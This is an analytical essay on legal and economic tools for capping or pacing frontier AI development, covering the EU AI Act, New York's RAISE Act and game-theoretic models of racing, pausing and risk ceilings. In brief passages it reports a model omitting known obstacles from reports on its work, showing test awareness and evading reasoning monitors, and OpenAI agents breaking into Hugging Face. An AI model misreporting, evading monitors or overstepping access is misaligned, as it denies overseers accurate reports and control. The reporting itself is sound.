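OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, two and a half to seven weeks later than an October launch would have been. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) noted that the release came days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. OpenAI therefore stood to lose from waiting longer, but the timing does not prove that competition decided the date.

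GPT-6.2 Astra is more dangerous than GPT-6 Astra in some respects. In a test on recently disclosed browser flaws, it ran its own code in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). It is also the first model OpenAI has released at the High level for AI self-improvement, the ability to help build better AI. OpenAI responded with stricter default limits on risky requests, and accepted that these made the model less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work.

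It is less clear whether OpenAI had solved the problem that stopped GPT-6.1. In the company's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, which resembles one of the two faults for which OpenAI had rejected GPT-6.1. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also highlights results showing that the model gave more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. If so, good test scores are weaker evidence of good behaviour than before. GPT-6.2 may still be a clear improvement on GPT-6.1, but only a pass mark fixed in advance, with scores for both models, would show whether GPT-6.2 had met the original standard or OpenAI had lowered it.

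Holding back a release also doesn't limit internal use. Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic have debated whether to keep future models for internal use only, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, and an Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. OpenAI now requires an alignment evaluation before Astra is used more widely inside the company. GovAI recommends that developers give independent evaluators continuous access similar to an employee's, and that the evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly. Such evaluators could confirm that a company had really paused, but they would need the right to alert people outside the company if it hadn't.

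### Legal limits on deployment

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce a deployment cap under the AI Act. Article 93 allows it to request that a provider restrict a general-purpose model's availability on the EU market, withdraw the model or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine. The Commission can also request measures to reduce a risk if its own evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. If the provider offers commitments in response, the Commission can make them binding. This would solve the main problem with company pledges, which is that a company can release itself from them.

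However, the power concerns the European market, so it has little effect on a model that a company in California uses only for its own research. A recall is also of little use against weights that people have already downloaded, though for hosted models the Commission can at least cut off further use. It can act quickly only if it learns of the danger quickly.

New York nearly adopted a more direct ban. The RAISE Act, as the state legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on condition of amendments that removed the ban and replaced most of the act with rules modelled on California's SB 53. From January 2027, large developers will have to publish and follow a safety framework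 and report serious incidents, but the state won't have a general power to block a dangerous release. The amendments also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

The original ban would have let a court decide whether a release like GPT-6 Astra's, with a refusal rate of 91.5% and further filters behind it, left an unreasonable risk. But "unreasonable" is vague, and a court would probably have ruled only after the release. Developers would have had good reason to be careful, but they would not have known the exact limit in advance.

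California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but it gives the state no right to stop anything. OpenAI also keeps its legal commitments separate from its own rules. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models subject to the EU's AI Act and uses legal compute thresholds, while its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law. A regulator may therefore have no power to enforce the rule that slowed Astra in August.

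### When competition speeds up deployment and when it delays it

Whether a legal bar on early deployment would help depends partly on how rivals behave without one. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model firms that choose when to deploy an AI system that may be unsafe. They find that competition can lead firms to deploy either earlier or later than would maximise their joint profit.

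Firms deploy early because being first is an advantage. In a hypothetical example, two firms each earn 5 if both wait until they have tested their models properly. If only one rushes, it wins most of the market and earns 6 after allowing for the risk of an accident, while the other earns 2. If both rush, each earns 3. Each firm earns more by rushing whatever its rival does, so both rush and earn 3 instead of 5.

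Choi and colleagues find that this race is more likely when the firms' technologies are more alike. One plausible reason is that a patient firm with a different design can take over the market if its rival's model turns out to be unsafe. If both models have the same flaw, the patient firm gains nothing from its rival's failure. The leading AI developers seem to have similar problems. Staff at both OpenAI and Anthropic worry that reinforcement learning teaches models to game their tests, so by this reasoning a race between the two is a serious possibility.

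Firms delay deployment when they can learn from a rival's experience. Suppose a firm earns 3 by deploying first, because it bears the risk of an accident, and 5 by following, because the first firm has already shown whether the technology is safe. If neither deploys, both earn nothing. Each would rather let the other go first, so both may hold back a useful product for too long. A ban on early deployment would not help and could lengthen the delay.

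The race can do harm even if the firms' joint interests match society's. In that case, an agreement between the firms would be enough to correct the timing, because the date that is best for them together is also best for everyone else. But if an accident would mainly hurt outsiders, the firms could agree on a date and still deploy too soon.

OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 fits neither pattern neatly. It slowed down in August although Anthropic did not, but it replaced its shelved model within weeks, during what Bloomberg called a heated battle for business customers. A ban on release would also leave one advantage of moving first in place, because a developer that uses a model such as GPT-6.2 Astra to speed up its own research gains a lead over its rivals even if it never sells the model.

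## Two rivals who would both rather stop: a model of overshoot

The firms in Choi and colleagues' model choose when to deploy, but rivals also choose how far to develop a technology that becomes more dangerous as it advances. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange and models two firms that both want to stop but still go too far. The firms know how dangerous the technology is and have no present bias, so any overshoot comes from their rivalry.

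### Profits, danger and stopping

Both firms develop at the same fixed speed, so a firm's technology level equals the time it has spent developing. Its profit rises with its own level and falls with its rival's. Either firm can stop at any time, but it can't start again, because rebuilding its teams and infrastructure would cost too much. A firm that stops keeps earning money from the technology it has already built, but it loses some of that income if its rival carries on.

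Each month there is some chance, called the hazard, of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. Fudenberg and Koh's examples are a loss of control over AI and an AI that helps someone build a deadly pathogen. The hazard depends only on the frontier, which is the level of the more advanced firm. If one firm stops, the other keeps moving the frontier and both remain in danger. The hazard is zero once both have stopped. Equivalently, disaster strikes when the frontier crosses a certain line, and the firms know the odds of where that line is but not its actual position.

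Suppose one firm has stopped and the other is considering a little more development. The extra work would raise all its later profits by some percentage but also put all of them at risk. The firm should continue as long as the percentage gain is larger than the probability of losing those profits.

A short calculation confirms this. If a firm earns a profit of π per month and discounts the future at a rate r, stopping now is worth π/r. Suppose it continues for a short time dt, at a hazard of λ, while its profit grows at a rate m. It earns π·dt in that time and is then left with an expected value of (π/r)(1 + m·dt − r·dt − λ·dt). Continuing is therefore worth (π/r)(m − λ)·dt more than stopping, so the firm gains by continuing only if m is greater than λ. This condition doesn't depend on r, so a patient firm stops at the same point as an impatient one.

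### How far the frontier goes

Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, pairs of plans in which neither firm would gain by changing its plan alone. They find that the frontier always ends up between two limits.

The lower limit is the point where a monopolist would stop. The model assumes that a more advanced rival never makes a firm's own progress less valuable, in percentage terms, and may make it more valuable. A firm with no competitor therefore has the weakest reason to continue. The last firm to stop in a race, whose rival is level with it or behind, goes at least as far as a monopolist would.

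The upper limit is the point where the next step would seem too risky even to a firm that always expects its rival to advance no further. In a close race this expectation is far too optimistic, because the firm counts on a lead it won't get. When both firms can see each other, neither goes past that point. If one stops there, the other really does face a rival that has stopped, so it stops too. Each firm can therefore end the race by stopping, and prefers this to racing on.

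The upper limit depends on how much a firm gains by getting ahead. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the firms divide a growing market according to their technology. With their numbers, the limit is about 1.0 units of development if the firms always split the market equally. If a lead of one unit wins 73% of the market, the limit rises to about 3.5 units, even though the technology is no safer.

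### A worked example

Take two firms with the following invented profit function, where a is a firm's own months of development and b is its rival's:

log profit = 0.07a − 0.001a² + 0.0009ab − 0.05b

A rise of 0.01 in log profit means about 1% more profit. The formula makes sense only for roughly the first three years of development. The hazard is 0.001 times the number of months the leading firm has spent developing, so it is 1% per month after 10 months and 3% after 30.

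One more month of development raises a firm's own profit by the fraction 0.07 − 0.002a + 0.0009b. For a monopolist, b is zero. For a firm that is level with its rival and assumes the rival will stay where it is, b equals a. If the firms decide together, each also subtracts what it loses when its rival develops for another month, which is 0.05 − 0.0009a. Setting each gain equal to the hazard gives the stopping month t.

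| Who decides | Gain = hazard | Month | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms together | 0.02 − 0.0002t = 0.001t | 16.7 | 13% |
| A monopolist | 0.07 − 0.002t = 0.001t | 23.3 | 24% |
| A firm that imagines its rival frozen | 0.07 − 0.0011t = 0.001t | 33.3 | 43% |

The chance of disaster is 1 − exp(−0.0005t²), which adds up the hazard over the months. The pair would stop earlier than the monopolist because much of what each gains by advancing comes at the other's expense.

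Without an agreement, both firms continue to month 33.3 in every equilibrium. If a firm thinking of stopping first at month 16.7 waits another month, its later profit will be about 6% higher. The rival will respond by running 0.3 months longer, and the firm will lose about 2% through lost business and extra risk. Waiting is therefore better, as it is in every month up to 33.3. With other profit functions, the rival's response can be much stronger. One firm may then drop out early to end the race sooner, leaving the other to stop somewhere below the upper limit.

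### Why both would sign a cap and neither would keep to it alone

The next table compares three outcomes, with each firm's starting profit set to 1. Expected profit is the final profit multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster.

| Outcome | Chance of disaster | Final profit without disaster | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop at month 16.7 | 13% | 1.36 each | 1.18 each |
| Both stop at month 33.3 | 43% | 1.74 each | 1.00 each |
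| One stops at 16.7, the other at 28.3 | 33% | 0.90 and 2.16 | 0.60 and 1.45 |

Racing to month 33.3 raises profit by 74% if nothing goes wrong, but the firms have only a 57% chance of getting there safely, so racing leaves their expected profit unchanged. A cap at month 16.7 would leave each firm 18% better off than racing would, so both would sign it. Discounting changes the size of the differences but not their order.

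Neither firm would stop at month 16.7 on its own. At that point, another month of development gains a firm 5.2% and exposes it to a hazard of 1.7%. If its rival also continues, the firm loses a further 3.5%, and the hazard and this loss together exactly cancel the gain. But a firm that expects its rival to stop does not count the 3.5% loss, so it continues until month 28.3. The rival that kept its promise to stop then has an expected profit of 0.60, which is lower than if both had raced.

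An enforcer would need a penalty of about 23% of a company's value to hold the firms to the cap, even if violations were certain to be discovered. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual turnover would be far too small.

If one firm stops alone, the chance of disaster in this example still falls from 43% to 33%, because a rival with a comfortable lead gains less from each further step. This counts against Jared Kaplan's remark that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training. But the benefit comes entirely from the term 0.0009ab, which makes progress more valuable against an advanced rival. Without that term, the rival would stop in the same month whatever the first firm did, and Kaplan would be right. Even with it, the firm that stops gives up 40% of its expected profit for a benefit that it shares with everyone.

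The firms' ideal cap still leaves a 13% chance of disaster, because they count only their own lost profits. That cap may be much too loose for everyone else.

### When news of a stop travels slowly

Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. During that delay, the firm that stopped loses business, and the disaster can still happen. A firm that has heard nothing can't tell whether its rival is still racing.

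They illustrate this with a constant hazard so high that both firms would be best off stopping together immediately. If we read their numbers as annual rates, the hazard is 1, so disaster strikes after a year of racing on average. A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 50%, its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 25%, and the discount rate is 10%. Stopping together is then worth ten years of current profit, while racing forever is worth 1.18 years. A firm that stops without its rival ever finding out gets only 0.74 years.

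With these numbers, stopping first is better than racing forever if the average detection lag is shorter than 15 years. If the lag is longer, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain, though there is also one in which they stop together. The 15-year limit is surprisingly high, because with a lag that long the other firm detects the stop before disaster only once in 16 times. But a successful stop is worth so much more than the race that even this small chance justifies trying. With a hazard of 0.6 instead of 1, the limit falls to seven years.

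Fast detection rules out endless racing, but it gives each firm a reason to let the other stop first. With an average detection lag of one month, the firm that stops first can expect 9.06 years of current profit, while a firm that waits for its rival to stop and then follows can expect 9.60. Neither will wait long for that extra 0.54 years, because every month in which both firms race costs each of them about 0.6 years of profit. Fudenberg and Koh prove that with fast enough detection, the expected overshoot past the upper limit is of the same order as the average lag.

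The proof requires a hazard that never exceeds some maximum, so it doesn't strictly cover the example with months, where the hazard keeps rising. But that example gives an idea of how much risk overshooting adds. If the firms overshot month 33.3 by three months, the chance of disaster would rise from 43% to 48%. Better monitoring could at most bring them back to 33.3. To stop at 16.7, they would need a way to punish a firm that continues.

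### When the rival might never stop

Monitoring helps less if a firm doubts that its rival would ever stop. Fudenberg and Koh allow for a "crazy" type of firm that races whatever happens. A rational firm that thinks the danger is imaginary would behave the same way.

There are two ways for reasonable firms to escape the race. One of them can stop first and hope that the other follows, or both can stop on an agreed date. Either way, a firm that stops beside a rival that never does gets 0.74 instead of 1.18. How much trust it needs before taking that risk depends on what it would do otherwise. With an average lag of two years and the numbers above, there are three regions:

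- If each firm puts the chance that its rival is reasonable below about 9%, every equilibrium is an endless race.
- Between about 9% and 17%, stopping together at once and racing forever are both equilibria. Neither firm is willing to go first, so the outcome depends on what each expects of the other.
- Above about 17%, stopping first is worthwhile if the rival seems likely enough to hold out. Two reasonable firms may still race forever, but the chance of this shrinks with the square of the odds that a rival is reasonable. At twice the threshold odds, it is at most one in four.

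These percentages are low because the assumed danger is extreme. With a hazard of 0.6 and the same two-year lag, the middle region disappears, and the firms need about 38% trust to have any chance of escaping the endless race.

Faster detection encourages a firm to stop first, since a reasonable rival will find out and follow sooner. But it undermines an agreement to stop on a set date, because each firm loses little if it races on for a while, checks whether the other has really stopped, and then follows. If both firms reason like this, neither stops on the agreed date.

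Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8% chance that its rival is reasonable. If the average detection lag is more than about 2.3 years, checking takes so long that an agreed stop can work. If the lag is between about seven months and 2.3 years, checking is quick enough to ruin the agreement, but the news still arrives too slowly for either firm to stop first, so every equilibrium is an endless race. Below seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile. If each firm thinks the chance that its rival is reasonable is under about 5%, even instant detection doesn't make stopping first worthwhile.

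A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm when trust is low and the firms rely on a date that nobody enforces. A binding cap would avoid this problem, because a firm that kept racing past the date to check on its rival would already be violating the cap.

### Firms that can pause and restart

Real pauses are rarely final. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 lasted 11 days, so news of it gave rivals much less assurance than an irreversible stop in the model would have. In a second model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets firms change their speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm developing at full speed. There is no danger while the frontier stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, there is a hazard until safety research catches up, even during a pause.

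The firms can race, or they can pace by advancing only as fast as safety research does. If the hazard is low, they can't sustain pacing. If it is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing at all times is not. At intermediate levels, both are equilibria, and the firms would prefer to pace. In one of the paper's examples, with payoffs measured in years of current profit if rates are annual, two firms that start level earn 0.40 by pacing and 0.345 by racing. But a firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival races earns 0.340, so it would rather race too.

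The threat of a race can keep firms to the slower pace. Each firm advances in step with safety research as long as the other does, and races forever if it finds the other has sped up. This arrangement is weak because a firm can develop a stronger model internally and reveal it only at deployment. By the time its rival finds out, the firm has a lead that the rival can't close.

The arrangement can survive more secrecy when the danger is greater. Suppose that full-speed development raises a firm's own profit at a rate of 20% a year and lowers its rival's at 10%, that the discount rate is 30%, and that safety research moves at half of full speed. If the hazard beyond the safe level is a constant 6% a year, the formulas in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* imply that pacing can survive only if internal progress stays hidden for no more than about ten months. At 9% the limit is about six years.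 Below 5% pacing fails even with complete openness, and from 10% upwards it can survive however long progress stays hidden. Racing from the start is an equilibrium in every case, so openness can make restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from letting an outside evaluator track their unreleased models, because this shortens the delay. Such an evaluator would look for acceleration, whereas the firms in *Racing to Ruin* need proof that a rival has stopped. Acceleration is probably easier to prove, because finding one hidden training run is enough, while proving that a rival has stopped requires ruling out every hidden run.

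### What the models leave out

The argument for the upper limit in *Racing to Ruin* extends to more than two firms, but the results on delay and trust don't necessarily. The model also doesn't include a cap that the firms could sign. Fudenberg and Koh calculate the value of a common stopping point only to measure the loss from joint delay, and leave open how firms would negotiate or enforce one. They don't consider how computing power might grow during a pause.

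Unlike real companies, both firms also know the hazard and agree on it. Work on climate treaties suggests that this matters. Barrett (2012) finds in *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes* that countries can easily coordinate to avoid a catastrophic threshold if they know where it is and the benefits of avoiding it are high relative to the costs. When they are uncertain where it is, coordination typically collapses. The firms in *Racing to Ruin* don't know where the threshold is either, but they agree on the odds, and each has far more influence over the outcome than one country among many. If the companies disagreed about the odds, one might see no reason to sign a cap that the other thought urgent.

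The assumption that danger ends with development is also doubtful, since people can misuse a finished model. In an appendix, Fudenberg and Koh let the hazard persist at the level it had reached when the last firm stopped. A firm then compares its profit gain with λ′/(r + λ), where λ′ is the amount by which further development raises the hazard. This fraction shrinks as the existing hazard λ grows, so a firm already in great danger has less reason to hold back. If the hazard is constant, λ′ is zero and stopping brings no safety. A cap agreed late may therefore be harder to sustain than one agreed early, and it would have to cover the use of models as well as their training.

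### Fewer rivals or fewer resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how the number of competitors affects the risk of catastrophe. In the model, firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds humans across a wide range of tasks, divide their resources between speed and safety. They decide once and can't react to each other during the race, so detection lags play no part. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk rises.

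Above a certain market size, the firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dropping out wouldn't protect them from a catastrophe that a rival caused, so each may as well try to win. As in *Racing to Ruin*, a company can sincerely warn about the technology and still build it. In these models, a firm can also slow its rivals by holding back. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the economists work, if one firm credibly commits to caution, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off.

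Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are less encouraging about limits on computing power. In their analysis, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner but can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe, depending on the size of the market. With few competitors, extra resources may make development safer because firms spend part of them on safety. This is a good argument against capping the number of chips a company may own, which would restrict safety research too. It is a weaker argument against capping the size of a training run, because the developer could still use its remaining chips to make its models safer.

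## Ceilings that move and ceilings on risk

The right cap on the size of training runs depends on how dangerous larger models turn out to be, which nobody knows when the cap begins. A regulator could change the cap as it learns more, or it could cap the danger instead of the computation. Economists modelled both approaches in 2026.

### A limit that changes with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a single firm deciding how far to scale up a new technology. The technology is either beneficial or harmful, and nobody knows which. The firm can learn by scaling up, which may do permanent damage, or by waiting, which delays the benefits. It can never scale back down. The firm is more willing to take risks than society is, because other people bear part of the harm or it would keep an outsized share of the gains. The regulator learns too, but never knows more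 than the firm.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's remedy is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator caps how far the firm may scale at each date and resets the cap as it learns. "Speed" here means how fast the technology grows from one period to the next, not a chip's FLOP/s. Below the limit, the firm chooses its own scale and pays nothing. The regulator sets the limit at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself with only its own information.

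Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new system benefits society by 10 a year if it is safe and harms it by 20 a year if it is dangerous. The chance that it is safe is 70%, and only the next two years matter. After the first year, tests will either raise the chance to 90% or lower it to 50%, with equal odds. Scaling up now has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = +1 a year, or 2 in total. If society waits, it gets nothing in the first year. In the second, scaling up is worth +7 after good results and −5 after bad ones, so society would scale up only after good results. Waiting is therefore worth 3.5 on average, compared with 2 for scaling up now, so society should wait.

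The firm bears only 5 of the 20 in harm. It expects 5.5 a year from scaling up now, or 11 in total, and 5.5 if it waits. It would scale up even after bad results, because it would still expect 2.5. The regulator therefore forbids scaling up in the first year and lifts the limit only if the results are good. Society then expects 3.5, compared with 2 without a limit and 0 under a permanent ban.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule, including any tax, guarantees society a better result when the regulator doesn't know what the firm knows or how much of the harm the firm bears. If the firm has no private information, the limit produces what the regulator would have chosen, and no rule can improve on that. If the firm knows more, it may stop below the limit. In the second year of the example, it does so only if it puts the chance of safety below one third. Society would want to stop at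 anything below two thirds, so whenever the firm stops early, society would want it to. The firm may also go up to the limit despite private doubts, but the regulator's estimate already averages over such cases.

A tax requires more information than the speed limit. After bad results, the speed limit stops both this firm, which expects only 2.5, and a firm that bears almost none of the harm and expects nearly 5. A tax of 3 would stop only the first firm.

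### Binding the developer but not the regulator

Other rules can match this guarantee, but Koh and Sanguanmoo show that these rules must impose the same limit. Such a rule might also charge the firm for scaling up and refund the money as the firm nears the limit. Once the firm had started, the regulator would want to cancel the refund to give the firm more reason to stop early. A plain speed limit has no refund to cancel, and if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, it is the only rule that offers the best guarantee and that the regulator would never later want to replace.

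Unlike a time-inconsistent developer, the regulator in this model does not need to precommit, because at every date it wants exactly the limit that its current evidence supports. It can therefore keep the power to revise the cap, while the developer must not have that power. A fixed cap would serve society worse, since the regulator could benefit from good news only by breaking its word.

The result depends on the regulator always wanting what society wants. A new government may have different aims from the old one, and companies may win a regulator over. A cap that is easy to tighten and hard to loosen protects against both, though it also delays loosening when there is good news.

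The model also assumes perfect enforcement. Exceeding the limit brings an infinite penalty, so no firm does it. A real regulator may be tempted to forgive a breach, as in Kydland and Prescott's flood-plain example. The theorem concerns the level of the limit, so a regulator that is free to move the limit may still need to commit to the penalty.

The assumption that scale is irreversible makes waiting more attractive. If society could switch the system off in the example, it would do better to scale up at once, gain the expected 1 in the first year, and withdraw the system if the results were bad. That gives 4.5 instead of 3.5. For a hosted model, a strict limit may therefore do more harm than good. The assumption is much more realistic for published weights and for knowledge of how to build the model.

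The limit in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model never falls because scale never falls, whereas Miotti expects that a ceiling on training compute would have to come down every year. The difference arises because the model limits the level of the technology, while Miotti's ceiling limits compute, an input developers need less of as algorithms improve.

The model has no rival firm or country either. If a foreign developer will scale up anyway, holding back at home protects society less, and the regulator may raise its limit for reasons unrelated to safety. The regulator may also want to use its restraint to persuade the other country to hold back. It then needs a commitment the other country believes, so Schelling's reason for binding oneself applies to the regulator even though Strotz's does not.

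Koh and Sanguanmoo do not say where the limits should be, who should decide or how to enforce them. They think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and scaling had taught people a great deal. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A regulator is meant to adjust an adaptive limit in response to incidents like this, but can do so only if it learns of them.

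### A ceiling on risk

A regulator that moves a limit on scale is trying to control danger. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, suggested capping the danger directly. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give the example of a rule that "companies must incur less than 1% existential risk per month". Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. Independent assessors would estimate each company's risk, and the government would enforce the ceiling. The group also lists simpler options that limit how companies use their computing power and models.

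A risk ceiling lets a company choose how to comply. Lifland and colleagues point out that companies would have a reason to use algorithms that are ten times less efficient but safer. A cap on training compute discourages this, because a less efficient algorithm uses up the allowance faster. Under a risk ceiling, a company with strong evidence that its next model is safe could also go ahead with it, whereas a compute cap would stop the model regardless of the evidence.

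A ceiling of 1% a month on the risk of catastrophe is less strict than it sounds. A company that always stays just under it has an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year. If three companies do the same for 30 months, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 60%.

### Hazard from use and hazard from advance

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, asks whether a regulator can promise both a ceiling on risk and that development won't fall too far behind. Gan separates two kinds of hazard. Hazard from use accumulates with every month a model of a given capability is in operation. Hazard from advance comes from creating a stronger model with properties nobody yet knows. It depends on how far capability rises, not on how long the rise takes.

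Suppose that running the current model carries a 1% risk each month and that developing the next one adds 9% in total. If the lab develops the next model in one month, the combined risk is about 10%. If it takes four months, the risk is about 13%, because the current model runs for three more months. Now suppose the lab spends three months on safety research that halves both risks, and then develops the model in one month. The risk is at most 3% during the research and 5% afterwards, so the total falls to at most 8%, but only because of what the lab learned during the delay.

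In the main version of Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, by contrast, the hazard disappears as soon as both firms stop developing. OpenAI's experience in 2026 suggests that risk comes from existing models as well as from new training. Its agents broke into Hugging Face while the company was testing models it had already trained, and the September incident happened during a training run. A ban on new training would have addressed only the September incident.

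In Gan's model the total hazard is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × pace] × e⁻ˢ,

where F is capability, h is the hazard from use, k is the hazard from each unit of advance, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves every later hazard, whatever its source. A lab divides its computing power between customers, safety research and capability research, the work of building stronger models. The regulator doesn't know how much safety knowledge a month of research produces.

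### Why a ceiling and a deadline may conflict

Gan takes most of the risk figures from the AI Futures Project's worked example, which covers the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance that humans irreversibly lose control of AI. The regulator allows each level of capability to arrive at most 12 months late, because a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. The ceiling on risk is about 1.6% a month for each of three companies, or 4.9% for all three together.

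Without any safety knowledge, the final model's hazard from use alone would be 2.82 a month, which means an average wait of about 11 days before disaster. That is 57 times the ceiling. Safety research has to halve the hazard 5.8 times to bring it down far enough. With the assumed productivity and all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months:

5.8 halvings × 2.9 months ≈ 17 months.

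The deadline leaves 18 + 12 = 30 months, so the two promises are compatible on this count. But if safety research is half as productive as assumed, the halvings take 34 months instead of 17.2, and the developer cannot keep both promises under any plan. It can keep both only if productivity is at least 17.2/30, or 57%, of the assumed value. A ceiling half as high requires one more halving and raises this minimum to 67%. With the original ceiling but only six months of allowed delay, the minimum is 72%.

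Even these minimums are optimistic, because a lab that puts all its computing power into safety research has none left to build the final model. The regulator also has to rule out lower productivity before it makes the promise. Gan notes that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard. His figure comes from the AI Futures Project's judgement that a system of independent risk assessment would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. He also assumes that a 12-month pause would have the same effect.

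### A plan that keeps both promises

Gan proposes that the lab put all its computing power into safety research for a year, then follow the original development path exactly 12 months late. Since its computing power doubles every six months, the lab would have four times as much by then. It could do the same capability research with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, leaving seven eighths for safety.

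This plan keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. Between 57% and 69%, Gan's results don't show whether any plan would work. At 69%, his plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of the AI services they would otherwise have received over five years. The 75% figure assumes that safety research is fully as productive as assumed, so the comparison understates how much the plan reduces the risk. At that productivity, the plan leaves a 2% risk.

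The next table compares plans at that assumed productivity.

| Plan | Keeps the ceiling? | Chance of catastrophe | Services lost over two years | Services lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | No | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| A year of safety research, then 5% of computing power for safety | No | 9% | 51% | 4.7% |
| 7.5 months of safety research, then 40% for safety | Yes | 8% | 52% | 4.1% |
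| A year of safety research, then 87.5% for safety | Yes | 2% | 100% | 13% |

The 75% is a judgement that Gan feeds into the model. The other risks and the service costs follow from it and from further assumptions about computing power, hazards and customers, so none of these percentages estimates the real danger from AI. Gan notes that other forecasters give much lower figures, such as 25% for an AI takeover by 2100, and that medians in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10%. If the risk at full speed were 10% and the ceiling stayed the same, the final model would need only about two halvings, taking about six months.

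The 13% loss also understates how hard the safest plan would be, because customers would get nothing for 30 months. The loss seems modest over five years because computing power keeps growing, so most of the value comes in the later years. Gan assumes that the company's computing power keeps doubling every six months, but a company without customers probably could not sustain that. Someone else would have to pay for the chips, or the lab would have to choose a plan that keeps some customers.

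The plan also relies on early safety research remaining useful for much stronger models. If half of that knowledge stops applying as capability rises, the plan needs safety research to be 7% more productive than assumed.

### How a lab can obey the ceiling and remain dangerous

A lab could obey the ceiling more simply by going at full speed until it reaches the limit and then slowing down just enough to stay there. In Gan's scenario this lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 64.5%, because the ceiling limits the risk in each month but not the number of risky months. The lab reaches the ceiling in month 13 and stays there for more than a year.

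If safety research is weak, obeying the ceiling in this way can increase the risk, because the lab spends longer operating dangerous models. If safety research is half as productive as assumed, and the underlying hazards are adjusted so that full speed still carries a 75% risk, obeying the ceiling raises the risk to 82%. If the hazards are left unchanged, full speed carries a 94% risk and the ceiling reduces it to 88%. In both cases the delay is far longer than 12 months.

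A cap on accumulated hazard would avoid part of this problem. For instance, a total of 0.1 over the whole period limits the chance of catastrophe to 9.5%, however long development takes. Gan notes that such a cap would conflict with a deadline in the same way. But it would remove the reward for staying just below the limit month after month.

The timing of a pause also matters. At full speed, three quarters of the risk falls in the last three months, but a pause then does little good because the existing model is already dangerous and little development remains that new safety knowledge could make safer. If safety research stays at its usual 5% of computing power, a short pause that starts in about month 16 or later raises the total risk. A 12-month pause at the start, with the computing power for capability research moved to safety, lowers the risk from 75% to 15%.

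Postponing a pause can be better if stronger models make safety research more productive and early findings become outdated. In a version where productivity triples and half of the early knowledge stops applying, the best time to start the pause is month nine. But waiting until then lowers the risk only from 30% to 27%, a small gain compared with the potential loss if the hazard rises sooner than expected.

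### Fixing shares of computing power in advance

A regulator could instead fix how a lab divides its computing power, an approach Gan compares with a risk ceiling. Fixed shares determine when each capability arrives but leave the risk dependent on how productive safety research turns out to be, whereas a ceiling limits the hazard and lets the dates vary with that productivity. In the scenario, the simple version of the ceiling causes a 25-month delay if safety research is half as productive as assumed and a 52-month delay if it is a quarter as productive. A government worried about a foreign rival might not tolerate either delay and would probably drop the ceiling.

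In the companion paper *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan asks how much a regulator loses by fixing constant shares before it knows how safety research works. The regulator limits how much service customers lose, to the equivalent of about two months of service in the main case, and allows at most 12 months of delay. Gan tries 13 versions of the safety technology, which differ, for example, in how productive the research is and how well its findings carry over to stronger models.

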